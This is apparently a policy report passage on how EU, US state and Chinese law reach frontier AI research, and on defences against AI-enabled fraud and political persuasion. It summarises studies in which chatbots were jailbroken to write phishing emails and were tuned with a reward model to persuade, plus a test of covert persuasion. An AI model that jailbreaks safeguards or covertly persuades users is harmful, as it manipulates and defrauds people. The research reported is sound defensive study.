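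The company could argue that its model serves only research because it helps design better models. Pistillo concludes that this defence works only if the company developed and deployed the system solely for scientific research and development. A model that also drafted contracts or sorted job applications would not qualify. Even a model used only to develop the company's next chatbot might not qualify, because recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Work done before internal use begins would stay outside the Act.

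The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for models that a company uses only in internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which are the ones most likely to do significant research inside a leading company.

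### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is easier to apply because it expressly mentions internal use. It covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A frontier model is one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company can therefore have duties under the law on the first day of a training run.

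Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including the risks of using their models internally. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), they must update the framework annually and report risk assessments to the state. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, generally within 15 days.

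SB 53 can turn a company's promises into legal duties, because a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of 12 companies and found conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI's policy, for instance, required safeguards during development once a model reached a "Critical" level of danger, regardless of release plans. If a large developer put such a promise in its framework and broke it, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer may change its framework, but must publish the change and the reason for it.

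New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but it exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. California's law has no such exemption. This makes little difference at present because hardly any university could pay for a run of 10²⁶ operations. But many large universities take in more than $500 million a year, so a university that did pay for such a run could have the same duties in California as a large company.

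The New York law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a model can fall under it without ever being on sale. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. An earlier version also applied to distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves them out. That omission matters for misuse because a distilled model is cheap to run and can keep much of the larger model's skill.

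Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California relies mostly on companies' own reports, so audits could improve oversight of how developers use their own models internally, which outsiders have few other ways to observe.

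### China's rule on public services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) come closer than the American laws to the line LeCun favours. They govern services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore don't cover internal use, however capable the model.

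Even so, a company that opens a public service takes on duties that concern its earlier research. For example, it must have trained its model on lawfully obtained data. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment.

### The federal review before release

The US federal government has no comparable statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of some models (R&D World, 2026). The order asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners". The administration decides which models qualify based on their skill at cyber operations, as measured by a classified benchmark.

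The review comes after most of the research but before deployment, so officials who find a dangerous skill can help the makers of vulnerable software prepare. But the review is voluntary, so the developer may decline to take part, and officials can't use it to stop a release. Testing for skill also avoids Ng's complaint that a model's size is a poor sign of danger, though outsiders can't check a classified test. Cheap open-weight models fell below the threshold in June, R&D World reports, and those are the models that attackers can most easily obtain.

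### One method from the university to open weights

Suppose university researchers find a better way to train AI agents to discover software flaws. They test it on a small model, using eight chips for two weeks. At the speed assumed above, that takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/2,500 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue and offices in San Francisco and Paris then uses the method in a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It first uses the model internally, then offers it to selected security firms, then opens it to the public and finally publishes the weights.

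| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| University experiment | No duties while the work remains research; publishing the model openly may end the exclusion | None, because the run is far below 10²⁶ operations |
| Large training run | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10²⁵ operations; signatories of the Code also assess risks during development | Publish and follow a safety framework; secure unreleased weights; protect whistleblowers |
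| Internal use | Disputed, but the case for coverage is strong if the Paris staff use the system | Assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to the state; report critical safety incidents |
| Release to vetted users | Full duties for a systemic-risk model if the company supplies it to customers in the EU | Publish a transparency report, unless the users mainly help to develop or evaluate the model |
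| Public interface | The same duties, and the company must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI and mark synthetic content | The same report, if the company has not already published it |
| Open weights | The same duties; an open licence brings no exemption for a systemic-risk model | Nothing substantial beyond the existing duties |

The law barely regulates the university research where the dangerous idea originates. That is probably right, because nobody could have predicted which of many small experiments would matter, and the same method helps defenders find flaws in their own software.

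Under both laws, most of the company's duties apply by the time it has its first outside customer. A firm that supplies the model to three banks has much the same duties as one that supplies it to three million people, so neither law follows Ng's suggestion of grading products by their reach. This approach suits network intrusion, where reach is a poor measure of danger.

Publishing the weights adds very little to the company's legal obligations, even though it is the only step in the example that the company cannot reverse. The Commission can seek a model's withdrawal from the market, but that would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Both laws therefore depend on the company assessing the risks properly before it publishes.

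### Regulating the company instead

Most of these rules apply only to particular models, identified by their training compute or capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should focus on the companies that develop the models. They accept that training compute was always a rough proxy for danger, but think it is becoming less reliable. Developers now combine several models in one system, and can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading ones at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month.

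Compute is also hard to count. A regulator must decide whether to include the operations used to make artificial training data, or those lost when a training run fails and restarts. If a company uses a regulated model to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a second model below the threshold, the regulator must decide whether the second model counts. A law could instead refer directly to dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

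Ball and Ramakrishnan are equally critical of relying on rules about use. A Texas bill, HB 1709, defined an AI "decision" so broadly that a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media. Users also can't do much about a flaw that arose in training, or about a company that lets a foreign government steal its methods.

Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose a law that applies to any company spending more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced general-purpose AI. The company would answer for its activities as a whole, including its security, staff vetting and internal use of models. It could report at regular intervals on any dangerous new abilities it had found, so nobody would have to settle what counts as a "new model". They compare this to financial regulation, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, whereas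 a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already deal with this by looking at who controls each firm, and the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. Proliferation is a bigger problem. If models well behind the frontier become dangerous, a law aimed at five to ten American companies won't cover most of the developers who matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, and recommend massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

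For fraud and intrusions, then, regulating the company could help mainly while only the leading developers have a new capability. SB 53 already moves toward regulating companies. A model's training compute brings its developer under the law, but the revenue test and many of the duties concern the company.

### Research as protected speech

In the United States, a limit on research might also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

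The leading case arose from the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, but the export rules required a licence. Bernstein argued that this stopped him from teaching and discussing his research, and a federal district court agreed that his code was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him, but its ruling covered only source code, which programmers read, and not object code, which only machines run. The court later withdrew that opinion, so the case set no binding precedent. A model's weights are more like object code, because no one can read ideas from billions of numbers.

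The protection would matter most if the government classified AI research, as it does nuclear weapons research under the Atomic Energy Act. Stopping scientists from publishing is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think the government might try to meet that test by citing the danger of AI that escapes human control. The government would find that much harder with fraud or propaganda, because many steps separate a research paper from a victim and other people can intervene along the way.

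A licence to train or release a model would be easier to defend. Even if the First Amendment applied, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing system as an administrative restraint, which can be lawful if it has proper procedural safeguards. Congress would probably have to pass a new law first, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim such important powers under older laws. The law therefore protects a researcher's freedom to publish ideas more strongly than a company's freedom to run 100,000 chips for a month, although people call both "research".

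### What the laws regulate

None of these statutes caps the size of a training run or requires a company to get permission before starting one, so they do not restrict frontier research as a pause would. All except China's measures still regulate how research is carried out before release, mostly by requiring the largest developers to notify, assess, secure and disclose. A company would have to stop training only if its own commitments required it, whether in the EU's Code or in a framework that California can enforce.

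Whether the law applies depends as much on the kind of harm as on the stage of development. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack or theft by deception that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight could qualify, but a voice-cloning fraud that costs a company a few million dollars is far below that threshold, and so is a planted news story. The EU's Code is broader and lists offensive cyber abilities and harmful manipulation among its systemic risks.

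American legislators have mostly addressed ordinary fraud and disinformation with rules that apply at the point of use, such as those on payments and political deepfakes. Among near-term harms, they have been most willing to regulate developers before they release a model when the risk is large-scale intrusion.

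## AI-enabled fraud and where it can be stopped

Most fraud is too small for the new American laws on frontier models to cover, so phone companies, online platforms, banks and the victims themselves have to stop it. They have several chances, because most scams follow the same series of steps. A fraudster chooses targets, contacts them, poses as someone else, persuades them, collects a payment and moves the money out of reach.

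### How much money is lost, and how much involves AI

People reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud made up $17.7 billion of that. The centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentioned AI | Share |
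|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a manager or supplier) | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Posing as a government official | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

The label depends on victims noticing the AI, so the true share is probably higher. The FBI infers from the investment figures that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the $893 million doesn't measure what AI added, because some of those people would have lost their money to a scam written by hand. If AI made each scam much more lucrative, complaints that mention it should show larger losses than others of the same type. They do for investment fraud, at about $145,000 each against $118,500. Romance scam complaints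 that mention AI show smaller losses than average, at about $30,000 against $40,000.

In Britain, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The whole increase came from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick the account holder into sending the money. Losses from this type of fraud rose 19% to £576 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier (Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026)). These totals do not separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

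### Choosing targets and making contact

Fraudsters used to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and spending hours tailoring a message to one person. A language model can now read what a person has posted online and write a tailored message for almost nothing, in many languages.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), the security researcher Fred Heiding and his colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 participants and counted how many clicked a link. Ordinary phishing emails drew clicks from 19–28% of recipients, and emails written by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30–44%. Emails that people designed using the V-Triad, a set of psychological rules, drew clicks from 69–79%.

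A year later the gap had closed. In a study of 101 participants, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the click rates were 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had improved.

Both experiments used small groups and models that are now obsolete. If the 101 participants were split evenly, each rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The result is good evidence that tailored emails beat generic ones, but only rough evidence that AI had caught up with the experts. Heiding and his colleagues expected models to overtake human experts soon, but even if everyone clicked, the rate would be less than double the 54% already reached.

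In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Simon Lermen later got commercial chatbots to write phishing emails and sent them to 108 older volunteers. About 11% fell for one. That rate is not directly comparable with the 54%, because the recipients and the emails were different. In all three experiments, a real criminal would still have needed a password or a payment after the click to complete the fraud.

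Some defences at this stage check where a message comes from, so they don't depend on how convincing it is. With caller authentication, the caller's phone company vouches for the caller's number with a digital signature, which the receiving company checks. This makes it harder for a fraudster to display a bank's number on a victim's phone, however good the cloned voice. But the signature doesn't identify the speaker, and a fraudster can still rent a genuine number or call through a messaging app.

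Platforms can check advertisers, for instance by confirming that anyone advertising investments is on a list of registered firms. UK Finance shared its members' intelligence with one large platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. UK Finance doesn't give the original detection rate, so this could mean a rise from 10% of such adverts to 13%, or from 60% to 78%.

In the first half of 2026, 58% of British authorised payment frauds began on online platforms and 16% on phone networks, but each group accounted for a third of the losses. The average loss was therefore about £4,700 for a case that began by phone or text message and £1,300 for one that began online. Advert checks could prevent many more cases, but phone companies would prevent a larger average loss with each case they stopped.

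### Impersonation and persuasion

In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The worker stopped suspecting one after joining a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fakes made with AI. The worker made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

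A few months later, a caller using a cloned voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, rang one of the company's managers about a confidential deal. The manager asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before, and the caller hung up. This check, like the rule about ringing back on a known number, works however good the imitation is. But employees have to use these checks, and fraudsters invent secret, urgent deals to discourage them from doing so.

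Such cases are memorable but seem to make up a small part of the losses. The FBI recorded just over $5 million in losses in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice. Investment fraud cost more than a thousand times as much, and it relies more on a long relationship than on one convincing impersonation.

Most of these investment scams involve cryptocurrency, which accounted for $7.2 billion of the $8.6 billion lost. In the typical scheme the FBI describes, a stranger makes contact by text message, social media or a dating app and moves the conversation to a messaging service. The victim pays into a fake trading platform, sees fake profits and invests more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

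Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run many of these scams from compounds where victims of human trafficking write the messages. A language model can hold thousands of different conversations at once, so it could replace much of that labour. Fraudsters also use AI to make videos in which celebrities or well-known executives appear to endorse the investment.

Technical defences are weak here, since a patient, friendly message contains nothing for a filter to detect. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI finds people who are being swindled and warns them. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being swindled, and estimates that this saved them $226 million. The approach works equally well whether the scammer is a human or a chatbot. But the FBI received more than 61,000 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud that year, so the operation reached only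 a small fraction of victims in time.

### Payment

A bank can see more of a fraud than most of its customers can, because it can see where the money is going. UK Finance divides authorised payment fraud into two groups according to whether knowing the destination helps the bank.

In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay a real person or company but sends the money to a criminal's account, as when an email pretending to be from a solicitor gives new bank details for a house purchase. British banks compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warn the customer if they differ. In "malicious payee" fraud, the victim pays the intended person, but that person is a criminal. The names match, so this check doesn't help, and a victim who trusts the payee will usually ignore other warnings. Investment scams also tend to begin with small payments that don't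 look unusual.

Losses from redirection fraud fell to about £139 million in 2025, just under a quarter of authorised payment losses, compared with more than half in 2020, while losses from malicious payee fraud rose 35% in a year to £437 million.

The redirection group includes scams in which fraudsters pose as bank staff, police officers or a company's chief executive. Voice cloning seems most useful for these scams, yet losses to them were at or near their lowest since 2020, even though cloned voices had become cheap and convincing since then. This is some of the best available evidence that a defence at the point of payment can keep working while attackers' tools improve.

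American figures suggest that the defences made the difference, rather than criminals losing interest in impersonation. US losses to people posing as government officials nearly doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million. American banks have no general duty to refund customers tricked into paying, and no single name-checking system covers them all. The two countries differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

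British law also allows banks to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which gives the customer time to talk to someone else. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam can call the police while the customer is still at the counter. UK Finance says the scheme prevented £59 million of losses in 2025.

### Moving the money

A fraudster who has received a payment still has to move the money out of the account before the bank notices. Criminals usually pass it through the accounts of "money mules", people who lend or sell the use of their accounts. AI can also help fraudsters open new accounts under false names. They use it to make fake identity documents and to generate video, which they submit in place of the selfie required from applicants.

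Once the money has been sent, speed matters most. When a victim reports a transfer quickly, the FBI's recovery team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money and, if it has already moved to another account, follows it there. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze 58% of it. The rate would be lower for fraud in general, because these were cases in which the team had a chance of recovering the money. The $679 million it froze equals less than 4% of reported fraud losses.

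Freezing one fraudster's account can protect other victims. In March 2025, an elderly property buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million to a fraudster posing as the company handling the purchase. The FBI had the receiving account frozen. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and contacted the city's bank, which recalled the transfer.

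Cryptocurrency weakens this defence, because victims can send it without a bank and no bank can recall it. Some of the best controls therefore don't apply to the largest category of loss. However, many victims first have to transfer money from a bank to an exchange, and either company could question the transfer.

### The scammer's arithmetic

A simple formula relates cheaper messages to the defences:

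**profit = N(pL − c)**

N is the number of people a fraudster targets, p is the share who pay, L is the average loss per victim and c is the cost per target. The numbers below are illustrative, with L fixed at $2,000.

| Situation | N | p | c | Profit | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 | 0.1% | $1 | $10,000 | 10 |
| AI cuts the cost | 10,000 | 0.1% | $0.05 | $19,500 | 10 |
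| Payment checks then halve p | 10,000 | 0.05% | $0.05 | $9,500 | 5 |
| The fraudster targets ten times as many people | 100,000 | 0.05% | $0.05 | $95,000 | 50 |

In the third row, the checks more than cancel what the fraudster gained from AI. The same checks would have reduced the original scam's profit to zero, because at $1 per target the fraudster needs one target in 2,000 to pay just to break even. With AI, each target costs five cents, so one in 40,000 is enough. The fraudster therefore still has a reason to carry on and contact more people, and the last row has five times as many victims as the first.

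The formula also suggests how much fraudsters could gain from better models. If a message already costs only five cents, making it free adds just $500 to the profit in the second row. To add more than that, a new model would have to persuade more people or get more money from each of them. Doubling p in that row would raise profit to $39,500.

The formula omits the fees that mules charge and the cost of talking to people who reply. These hardly affect the comparison for a scam that takes one email. But in an investment scam that lasts for months, most of the work comes after the victim first replies, so a model that could handle the whole relationship might save the fraudster much more than one that only wrote the first message.

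### Making banks and platforms pay

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud, up to £85,000, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The victim's bank and the receiving bank share the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mule accounts among its own customers. The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses that make domestic payments.

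In the rule's first year, banks refunded £173 million, or 88% of the losses it covered, according to Computer Weekly, citing the Payment Systems Regulator. That implies the rule covered about £197 million of losses, roughly a third of all authorised payment fraud recorded in 2025. Banks also refund some losses outside the rule, and City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* puts total refunds at £354 million, or 61% of all authorised payment fraud losses.

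The rule has clearly helped victims, but there is little sign that it has reduced fraud, since losses rose in its first full year. UK Finance, whose members pay the refunds, says "Reimbursement is important, but it is not stopping the fraud." The rise may have other causes, though, so it doesn't prove that the rule failed. People who expect a refund have more reason to report a scam, and many investment scams that came to light in 2025 had begun years earlier. Criminals also attempted more scams. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, counted 62% more attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025.

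Platforms and phone companies have no such duty to refund victims, even though most of these scams start on their services. UK Finance wants them to contribute to the cost of prevention and wants online marketplaces to verify their sellers. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but they are right that a bank sees a malicious payee scam only at the end, when the victim already trusts the criminal, whereas a platform could have rejected the advert that started it.

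Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, provides for duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of around A$50 million for serious failures. A victim can seek compensation from a business that neglected its duties, but has no automatic right to a refund.

It is too early to tell whether the Australian law works better than the British rule. Reported losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, to A$2.0 billion, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting Scams* (2025), but Parliament had not yet passed the law. The centre opened in 2023 to coordinate government and business, so cooperation without the new duties may explain part of the fall.

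### Whether fraud needs frontier models

Fraud fits the strong claim fairly well. The criminal has to get the money through someone else's payment system, and several of the best defences work whatever model the criminal uses. Old models can also do most of the tasks that AI performs in a scam. The systems that matched human experts at phishing date from 2024, and a fraudster can run an open-weight model with no company watching. All of these tools would still be available if frontier research were limited.

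Rising losses are consistent with the claim that fraud can be countered without restricting frontier AI research, because much of the remaining harm occurs where nobody has properly applied the defences. Platforms still carry fraudulent adverts, and cryptocurrency payments escape many of the checks that banks make. A cap on the size of training runs would fix neither problem.

Long investment and romance scams are the main reason to doubt that fraud can be countered without restricting research. They cause the largest losses, and the payee check doesn't stop them. They also depend on persuasion over weeks or months, which a more capable model might do better as well as more cheaply. If so, limits on research could prevent some harm that banks would miss. Phishing experiments can't show how much, because they end when the recipient clicks. A better test would have successive models run an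 entire simulated scam, with harmless stakes and consenting participants, and measure how many people agreed to pay and how much. If the newest models did no better than those from two years earlier, fraud would give almost no reason to restrict research.

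## Influence operations and what better models add to them

An influence operation succeeds when readers believe a story or decide not to vote, and no third party can block that step the way a bank can block a payment to a fraudster. Defenders therefore have to act earlier, while the operators are still making their material or looking for an audience.

The operators of an influence campaign produce content, then distribute it through fake accounts, websites that look like newspapers, or real journalists who don't know where a story came from. The content then has to change somebody's mind. AI has made production very cheap, and a chatbot can persuade people better than an article can. Distribution is usually the hardest part, so a more capable model matters most if it helps operators find an audience.

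### Producing content

OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model, partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation. The worry about the quality of AI-written propaganda was reasonable. Bengio and colleagues summarise an experiment with 8,221 people in which real covert propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 23 percentage points, and propaganda written by a version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, raised it by 21. If a model that old nearly matched real propaganda, later models can't add much to the quality of a written article.

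Later models have added more to video, voice cloning and translation than to writing. Writing was never a serious obstacle for a state. Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, employed hundreds of people to run false accounts around the 2016 US election. Cheap content helps small groups more, because they could not have paid that many people.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) measured how much this matters and what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others.

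The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults and asked them to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Participants then talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a particular position. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

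Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its sample was much smaller and so less able to detect small differences.

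The experiment also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| A hundred times as much training compute | 3.19 |
| OpenAI's revision of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
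| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Training on examples of successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave open-weight models of different sizes the same post-training, and the larger ones persuaded more people. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, however, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, probably a much larger model, moved them by 10.5.

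The method that most increased the persuasiveness of open-weight models uses a "reward model", which predicts how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. For each answer, the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies and sends the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that fine-tuning will make tiny, publicly available models as persuasive as the largest commercial systems.

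However, fine-tuning the small model on successful conversations added almost nothing. The gain came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations. Anyone copying the method in 2025 would have needed a large model to choose the small one's replies, as well as thousands of people to practise on. The first requirement is now easy to meet, because the best open-weight models far exceed GPT-4o.

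These results suggest that a cap on training compute would do little to limit persuasion. If training compute grew fivefold each year, persuasion would rise by about 1.1 points a year on the fitted trend. But frontier research also includes post-training, and OpenAI's revision of GPT-4o raised persuasion by three times that much in seven months. A rule that slowed every kind of improvement would therefore limit persuasion more than a compute cap would, but it still wouldn't affect an operator who tuned an existing open-weight model.

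Factual claims, true or false, explained much of the difference in persuasiveness between the models. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. As the models made more of these claims, their accuracy fell. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so a filter that caught every false claim might leave much of a chatbot's influence intact.

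### Are newer models more persuasive?

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give more weight to general ability and conclude that recent gains in it have made models substantially more persuasive. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in two rounds, in August and November 2025. In the first round, conversations with the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. An earlier study using Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between AI and campaign adverts.

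Their own two rounds don't show a clear trend, though. On the minimum wage, GPT-5 moved opinion by 14.5 points and its predecessor GPT-4.1 by 11.7, but Gemini 3 did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grok 4, which was tested in both rounds, moved opinion by 12.7 points in the first and 10.7 in the second. A gap of two or three points may therefore reflect differences between the rounds, since only the second made every chatbot argue against the participant's existing view. The rounds were also only a few months apart, so a slower improvement could still be happening. The comparison with campaign videos is also uneven, because the chatbots had more of each person's time. They wrote a median of 614 words, while the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

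### Persuading voters

Opinions on policy questions such as college tuition may be easier to change than a choice between presidential candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments on candidate choice that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers chose the model's side at random and measured participants' candidate preference on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

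*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while a pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The first effect was about four times that of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a lot about both candidates. About a third of the effect lasted a month.

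Conversations with models can also change what people do, which matters because a shift of a few points on a preference scale is not the same as a change in votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 British adults in which models asked them to support real causes. The effects were sizeable even when participants had to sign a petition with their own name and email address.

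### Getting people to listen

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and researchers normally pay participants. An influence operator has to find people who will talk to a chatbot about politics for nothing. A simple formula shows why this matters:

**average shift in a population = share of people reached × shift in each person reached**

Suppose a chatbot gets one adult in 1,000 to have a political conversation and shifts the views of each by 10 points. The average shift across all adults is then 0.01 points. On Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate, a model trained with ten times the compute would raise that to about 0.012. If the operator kept the old model but got two adults in 1,000 to have the conversation, the average would rise to 0.02.

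*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. These figures include the cost of getting people's attention. The saving is useful to a campaign but too small to transform politics, though it could grow if reaching people became easier.

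One way round the problem would be to persuade people who came to the chatbot for something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 registered American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot that participants used for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each participant's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

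Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on basic income, those effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The models themselves were capable of persuasion. In a separate survey experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 moved views on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. The difference suggests that the choice of model matters, but even the weaker one was persuasive once people were discussing the subject.

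The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw a mention, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about economics. Those who did see the arguments still changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, probably because the mentions were short. On average, the treated group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

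This experiment tested what a chatbot's owner could do with a cautious hidden instruction. An owner who trained the model to persuade might achieve more, but would be easier to catch. A foreign agency would normally have a harder task, because it doesn't control the chatbots people already use. But it can reach people where they already argue about politics, such as on social media.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

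Many commentators expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) to disrupt the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI use from that year and found that half were not meant to deceive. They thought people could have made fakes similar to the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined.

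Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. The true share is probably higher, because text written by a model can be hard to recognise. But the figure is also low because people can easily mislead others without AI, for example with an old photograph and a false caption.

By 2026, AI was a normal campaign tool in the United States. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The multiple is so large because 2024 spending was so low, at most about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the 2026 adverts.

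By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 adverts made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

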